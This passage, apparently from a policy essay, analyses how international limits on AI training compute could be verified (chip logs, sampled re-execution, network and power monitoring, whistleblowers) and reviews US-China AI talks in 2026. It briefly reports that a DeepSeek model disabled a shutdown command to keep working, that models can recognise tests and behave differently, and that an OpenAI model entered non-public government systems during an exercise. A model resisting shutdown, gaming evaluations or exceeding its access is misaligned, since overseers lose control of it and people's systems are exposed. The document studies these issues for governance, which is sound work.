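| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | private contact with staff | anything staff reveal beyond the violation | catching a small, loyal team |
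| Interviews | answers from staff | regular questioning of staff | anything staff let slip | telling when staff lie |
| National intelligence | what spies and hackers find | none | anything they find | knowing what they missed |

More layers improve the chance of catching a cheat, but only if they fail for different reasons. If each of six layers independently caught half of all cheats, together they would catch 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. A state that could defeat the security of its AI chips might also be able to defeat that of the sensors, and a small, loyal team would be hard to detect through whistleblowers or interviews. If the six layers worked only as well as two independent ones, they would catch 75%.

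Logs kept by the chips would be the most complete evidence. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved system software. That software could sign a certificate recording which code and data had produced each model, and count the certificates so that the owner could not delete one without detection. Developers published a limited version of such certificates in 2023.

The weakness is the chip's own security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official rating. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 flaws in such features from Intel and its competitor AMD in 2024. Some flaws cannot be fixed once the chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody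 can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. An American inspector would therefore have to trust a Chinese chip, or a Chinese inspector an American one.

### Checking a sample behind closed doors

Inspectors can avoid relying on the AI chips by putting simpler devices around them and repeating some of the work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues propose that network equipment should produce "cryptographic commitments". A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can recover the data from the string, but if the owner later changes the data, the string no longer matches. Together with the sampling that Baker and colleagues describe, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

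1. While the data centre works, the network equipment calculates commitments to the data, and the inspector receives only those strings.
2. The owner declares what the chips were doing.
3. The inspector picks some of the declared work at random.
4. The owner sends the relevant data, code and model to a separate data centre that both sides guard.
5. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, and then repeat the work to see whether they get the declared result.
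6. The inspector learns whether the work passed, and nothing else leaves the building.

In one arrangement, the inspecting state supplies the computers and makes sure that nobody has tampered with them, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. Harack and colleagues propose instead that both states build and run the facility together. Either way, the model stays secret even though foreign computers have processed it.

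A modest number of random samples can be enough to detect false declarations. If 5% of the declared work is false, 100 samples have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4% chance of including some of it. If 1% is false, the chance is 63%, and the inspector needs about 300 samples to reach 95%. These numbers do not depend on the size of the data centre. But 1% of the work done by a million chips in a year is 3.65 million chip-days, which is more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

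Repeating samples of a training run takes a lot of computing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If the owner saved 10,000 snapshots of the model, repeating the training between 100 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring snapshots would take 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. With 100,000 snapshots, the same number of samples would take about three days, but the owner would have to store ten times as much data.

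A state might also forge a training record that gives the declared results when inspectors repeat it, without having done the declared work. To make this harder, inspectors could require random starting values and a random order of training data, and check that each snapshot of the model shows signs of the data it had just seen. Researchers have done only limited tests of these defences, and Baker and colleagues admit that someone may find a forgery they have not thought of. Honest work can also fail to repeat exactly because chips introduce slight random differences, though in some training experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

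### Measuring from outside

Even if every declared job is real, the declarations may leave out some of the chips' time. Chips training one model together must exchange far more data than chips answering questions, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry text answers but not the updates that larger groups of chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but would not see any code. The designers would have to keep the limit tight enough to block new methods that let distant chips train together while exchanging less data.

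Recording the data that passes through the cables would reveal more but would be harder. The fastest links, which connect individual chips, can carry enough data to fill a one-terabyte disk in a fraction of a second, so a tap could record only a sample. Nobody has yet found a way to show from the recorded data that a cluster did only what its owner declared. Many clusters also encrypt their traffic, so their owners would have to share the keys or stop encrypting.

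Electricity use is simpler to measure but harder to interpret. A chip may run at anything from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the software, so an inspector cannot convert power directly into FLOP. She has to estimate how much power the declared work should have used, compare that with the meter reading, and allow for a margin of error.

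How much error she can tolerate depends on how many chips the country has. At the same speed as before, this is the share of chip time she would have to account for to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days:

| Chips in the country | Chip-days in 90 days | Share she must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 million | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 90 million | 97% |
| 10,000,000 | 900 million | 99.7% |

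The margins at separate sites add up if the chips can train together from a distance. A fixed limit therefore becomes harder to verify as a country buys more chips, even if nobody gets better at cheating. Baker and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and expect methods that measure chips from outside to work best in the early years of an agreement. More efficient training methods also make the limit harder to verify, because a country can then reach the same capability within a smaller margin.

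### The number of people who have to keep quiet

Inspectors could also rely on staff to report violations. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for several well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people may know about a forbidden run.

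Rewards might encourage more insiders to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which awarded $83 million to three people who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. But someone who reports a secret state programme to a foreign inspector may face prison or worse. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, since Pasechnik defected more than 15 years after Biopreparat was founded. Regular private meetings between staff and inspectors would help if the state allowed them.

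Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three of their six layers, although they say the reliability of these methods is unclear. Harack and colleagues consider personnel-based methods less suited to supporting an agreement on their own. Both groups value these methods partly because they are quick to set up. The Soviet case suggests that Harack and colleagues are right not to rely on them too heavily.

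### How close the designs are to use

Harack and colleagues choose assumptions meant to make verification hard. They assume that many scattered data centres can train one model with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even the sensitive work that armies and intelligence agencies do with AI. They still conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. Rules on AI-controlled weapons and other mobile devices are an exception, because the technical and political obstacles are both severe. They also find that governments and companies can improve the prospects for verification by starting research and policy work now.

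Baker and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, but say the cost and time of installing their network scheme on a large scale are unknown. They also think reasonably precise measurements might require a separate sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

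Scher and Thiergart write that the "vast majority" of the approaches they studied need years of research. One of the more promising is a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They say inspectors with more access can often do the same job where the technology is not ready, though this may be less reassuring to a military that is nervous about giving them that access.

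Several AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have a feature called confidential computing, which provides the sealed area that Scher and Thiergart would use for exchanging test results. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy software. Such a pilot can show whether cooperative partners can make the software work, but it is a much weaker test of whether the chips would resist a state's intelligence service. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

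Little money had gone into closing that gap. In early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no work. The research grants they mention for secure devices of the kind Scher and Thiergart favour came to $4.1 million in 2024, enough to buy about 137 AI chips at $30,000 each. A further $2 million to $10 million was announced in 2025 for related hardware.

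### When better monitoring is also better spying

Daley doubts that better instruments would be enough to produce an agreement. He starts from Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and argues that AI makes it self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital then use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspection, which makes the first state fear spying more. Better analysis lets inspectors detect more, but also infer more about everything else.

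The methods for keeping a model secret only partly address this concern. If the guarded data centre sends out one yes-or-no answer a week for each of 100 sites, it releases 5,200 bits a year, and leaking a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about a billion years. But the inspecting state would also have the declarations, the chip counts and perhaps the power readings. By combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, it might work out how often a laboratory runs large experiments, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve the military. It could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

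Baker and colleagues are less worried about such information because they consider facts about data centres much less sensitive than models and code. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This argument works well for a commercial data centre whose owner has announced its size, but is less convincing for a site where an army trains its own models. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities apart from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit one without seeing the other. They also want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before a military moved them to a secret location.

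As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. It should be technically possible to separate the evidence of compliance from the secret, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The scanner at the Soviet missile factory came close to meeting this requirement, because it measured one stage of a missile and left the canister shut. Daley mentions recent research that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he regards it as conjecture that this would work for a whole system facing a hostile state. Filters on the inspectors' equipment also cannot restrict what the rival's spies learn elsewhere.

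Who carries out the tests also matters. Baker and colleagues consider fixed programs, human auditors and AI auditors. A fixed program reveals the least, but its programmers have to foresee every kind of cheating. A human can investigate something odd but will remember what she saw. An AI auditor could investigate as a human does, and the two sides could then erase its memory. It is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough for this, and each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the auditor.

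History supports Daley only in part. Better satellites helped make the SALT agreement possible, even though they were also very useful for spying. The superpowers could not restrict each other's satellites as a state can restrict inspectors, so fear of spying did not reduce what the satellites could record. Daley's cycle is more likely where monitoring needs consent, as it would inside a data centre. Even there, an improvement that helps inspectors detect a forbidden run more than it helps them spy should make agreement easier. Daley allows for this, since he says only that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement.

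Daley and the Oxford group disagree less about the engineering than about how much it can settle. Harack and colleagues say that a perfect version of their scheme would fully resolve the trade-off, but accept that no real scheme will be perfect. Daley thinks governments will fight over whatever uncertainty remains, as they fought over the number of test-ban inspections. He suggests that scientists from both sides test possible systems together before negotiating positions harden, measuring what each system detects and what it leaks. Seismologists took two decades to do similar work for the nuclear test ban.

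### Warning before the model is copied

Two decades would be far too slow for AI, and even a month's delay in detecting a run could be too long. Daley writes that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". At one byte per parameter, V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive and take about nine minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

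The Soviet Union could undo its violation at Krasnoyarsk because the radar was a large building in a known place, but a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Late discovery still has some value, because a state needs many chips to use a large model on a large scale, and inspectors watching those chips could make that difficult. The prospect of eventual discovery might also deter a cautious government. But inspectors could not make the state forget what it had learned from the run, or easily stop it from using the model on a small scale.

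The frequency of inspections therefore matters as much as their quality. On 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29 days. If inspectors check once a week and have a 30% chance of noticing the run each time, they have a 76% chance of catching it before it finishes. If the two governments then need two weeks to agree on what the evidence means, only the first two checks come early enough, and the chance drops to 51%. On a million chips, the run takes three days. Most such runs would start and finish between weekly checks, and inspectors would have about a 12% chance of noticing one before it finished.

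The two-week argument is realistic, perhaps even optimistic. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause. Each step is sensible because a false accusation could wreck the agreement, but the chips may keep running during the process. Daley wants evidence collected during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

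A faster option would be chips that automatically slow down or stop unless they keep receiving a digital licence, which inspectors would withhold if the logs showed a violation. But a state that controlled the licences could switch off its rival's data centres in a crisis. To reduce that risk, the designers could require several parties to approve a shutdown, or let the inspected state issue its own licences while inspectors watched. Under the second arrangement, inspectors would be warned of a forbidden run but could not stop it.

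Secrecy gives states a reason to delay inspection. Harack and colleagues list the delay between an activity and its verification among the terms that states will have to negotiate, because older information is usually less dangerous to reveal. A military might be willing to let inspectors examine last year's training runs. But if it insisted on a delay of even one month, a run on 100,000 chips would be over before inspectors saw it.

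## What the United States and China accepted in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither country promised to let the other inspect its AI data centres. American officials described two further understandings, though mostly in speeches and interviews.

### Two texts from one summit

President Trump and President Xi held their first meeting of the year in Beijing in May. The agency summary of the White House fact sheet on the results, published in Hindustan Times as *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers trade boards, aircraft and Iran but does not mention AI. Officials had evidently discussed AI by the autumn, because both governments called the talks due in November the "next exchange". The earlier exchange may have been only a meeting in New York on 20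 September, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the New York talks did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal.

Within a week it had. After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own list of results. The AI passages below come from the White House text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026):

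| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits of SI | risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a bilateral channel for SI incidents | a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses only "AI". The difference could affect what officials report, since an accident with an ordinary military drone is an AI incident but hardly a superintelligence incident.

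Neither text mentions AI chips, training runs or inspection, so a planner who had overestimated the size of the other country's programme would learn nothing from the September agreement that might correct her estimate.

### What November added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's September summary had not listed testing or human command among the dialogue's subjects, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

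Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese foreign ministry said that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". Its account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

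The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne published the Reuters report of his remarks as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the meeting contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

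Each of these items could correct a different mistake:

| Item | Who has stated it | Mistaken belief it could correct | Check announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | both governments, in writing | that an accident was an attack | none |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | both governments, in writing | that the rival ignores the risks | none |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | that the rival releases models without testing them | none |
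| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | that the rival would let a machine start a war | none |

### Telling an accident from an attack

The incident channel addresses a real problem. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that it was not under attack if something similar happened between them. He thought a hotline could be "a step in the right direction".

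In proposals published before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai considered an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network. Leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered the interference, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang wanted a dedicated military hotline for such cases.

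A hotline message is more convincing if it arrives early. Suppose American officials find Chinese AI agents inside a power company's network, and would ordinarily put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. If China says only after a complaint that it was an accident, the estimate should hardly change, because an attacker would say the same. But an attacker would rarely give away its own operation before anyone had noticed it. If it would do so 5% of the time, and a government responsible for a real accident would give early warning half the time, then after a warning the estimate should be

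(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.015 / 0.365 ≈ 0.04

If no warning came, the estimate should rise to about 45%. A working channel would therefore make silence more suspicious.

Governments may not know about an AI accident in time to warn anyone. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the proposed channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which carried New START notifications about weapons the governments owned. The most advanced AI, however, is privately owned, and American regulation is light. Some recent break-ins by AI systems became known only because the companies reported them, in a few cases months later.

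If company reports reached the Chinese government early enough in only one accident in ten, an early warning would lower the American estimate to 18%, and silence would leave it at about 31%. The channel would be much less useful, even if both governments used it honestly. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless states also regulate their AI companies. That goes a little too far, since governments could still use the channel to ask each other questions, but they could not rely on it for early warning of accidents.

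The two governments have also not said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked AFP whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. American descriptions vary. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* suggested that warnings might cover rogue AI anywhere in the world. In November Bessent described alerts about a country's own models.

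An episode in October shows why the wording matters. A group with roots in California reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said that it had found no deliberate targeting and that the activity came from evaluations of other developers' models. If each country has to report only incidents involving its own models, it is unclear who would have had to report this one. Outsiders also had no obvious way to check Tencent's explanation.

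Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what each side should do after an alert. The arms control centres started with fixed message types, so officers knew what to send and when. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on similar short forms could make the two governments settle technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. Settling them may be the channel's main benefit at first.

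### What an exchange of tests would show

Trump told CBS News in November that "China has no guardrails" except for what Xi says. But Beijing has complex rules on how companies and others may use AI, and some Chinese companies are deliberately limiting their models' hacking abilities, according to the AFP report *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (Khaleej Times, 2026). An exchange of testing practices could correct Trump's belief without revealing how many chips anyone has.

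Chinese companies have done little to correct it themselves. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested a recent small DeepSeek model and found a clear improvement on earlier ones, though in some tests the model still disabled a shutdown command so it could keep working. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said that DeepSeek put much more effort into safety than before, "but they do not announce this", and urged AI laboratories to be more transparent. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese laboratories are afraid to reveal anything that might damage the reputation they are struggling to build abroad.

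Practices are weaker evidence than results. A laboratory can describe an excellent test and then skip it or ignore its results. Results can also mislead. Li warned that an advanced model can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

The exchange could also alarm China. American companies submit models for government testing voluntarily, and Al-Sayed finds little independent monitoring. A Chinese official who had assumed that Washington closely controlled its laboratories would learn that it did not. This accurate information might make the official less confident that a warning would arrive through the incident channel.

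Chan expects cooperation to begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research organisation GovAI, expects more from researchers who compare their tests than from binding agreements between governments. Researchers can at least repeat a test on a released model, so they do not have to trust each other's results.

### Humans in military decisions

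Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement leaves its scope uncertain. In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A promise covering any decision would apply to a drone choosing a target, but one covering only major actions would allow a country to let the drone choose as long as a general had started the attack.

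Jiang had anticipated this problem and wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, because otherwise they could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The only earlier commitment of this kind was narrower. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has announced a way to check the new promise. Checking it would be hard because the same software could recommend an attack to an officer or launch one without approval. Both countries also have a military reason to speed up decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies. He supports limits because he fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. The promise as worded would allow an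 officer to approve every recommendation within two seconds.

The statement still has some value as a public standard. A government that later gave AI more freedom would have to explain why, at least if it admitted making the promise. It would be easier to hold China to the standard if Beijing had written it down.

### The slowdown neither side wants

At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position". Bessent similarly said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump's statements are compatible with a direct arrangement with China, such as the incident channel, but not with one that would make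 the United States lose its lead.

China asks for more rules but is suspicious of a slowdown. In July Xi called for shared international rules and technical standards. He also wanted more "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which a domestic regulator could provide. When American companies proposed slowing development, China suggested that a slowdown could be used to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware.

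The two governments worry about different slowdowns. If the United States led by seven months and paused alone for six, China would almost catch up, as Trump fears. If both paused for six months, the United States would keep its seven-month lead, which is what Beijing suspects Washington of wanting. Verification could help with Trump's objection by showing that China had paused too, but it would not help with China's objection and might strengthen it by proving that the lead was being preserved.

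Both September texts include China's stated terms for the wider relationship, "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". On transparency, reciprocity may not be enough for Beijing, which has long held in nuclear diplomacy that openness favours the stronger side. Khrushchev seems to have rejected Open Skies for a similar reason. According to the American text, Trump argued in September for three-way nuclear talks with Russia and China, but China's list of results does not mention them. If Beijing applies the same reasoning to AI, it will see even an equal exchange of chip counts as favouring the stronger side.

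Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His explanation fits the cautious agenda, since the country in the lead can discuss tests and accidents without risking its advantage.

### Why chip controls discourage a chip count

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures also cover chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, remained the best one China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line".

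These measures give China more reason to hide which chips it has. American officials could use a complete declaration to find the suppliers of any smuggled chips and the foreign data centres that rent to Chinese customers, then close those routes. If China declared a large number of Chinese-made chips, Washington might also restrict the machines and materials that Chinese factories need. Beijing has not stated these concerns, and its September statement did not mention chips, so the argument is inferred from China's incentives.

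The controls may also reduce what the United States knows. Each licensed sale leaves a record, and operators of foreign data centres usually know who their customers are. Chips made in China are harder to count. Suppose China has 200,000 advanced chips. If it bought 100,000 of them under licence and American analysts can estimate the rest only to within 50%, they would put the total between 150,000 and 250,000. If it bought only 20,000 of the 200,000 under licence, the range would widen to between 110,000 and 290,000.

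Bessent's remarks show how easy it is to misread the existing records. He noted that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips, and judged China "probably many years behind". Few orders could mean that China's chip industry is struggling, but they could equally mean that China has enough chips of its own or is getting better ones illegally. American authorities were examining alleged smuggling at the time. A credible Chinese chip count would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Beijing has little reason to provide one while it might lead to tighter controls.

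If Washington eased the controls in return for a verified inventory, it would give up some of the advantage Bessent wants to protect. Washington also kept the controls out of the September talks.

### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to write an action plan for what they call a relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The plan would be an obvious place to define an AI incident, though neither government has said the plan will include a definition.

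The two militaries have done some of the most practical work. After the September summit, Beijing announced that they would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and differing views within the American administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

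On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, tried to reassure China that the United States was not seeking to strangle it or change its regime, though he said the United States did insist on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. China cannot check what the United States will want in ten years, so it may well treat the export controls, which it can observe, as better evidence of American aims than Colby's assurance.
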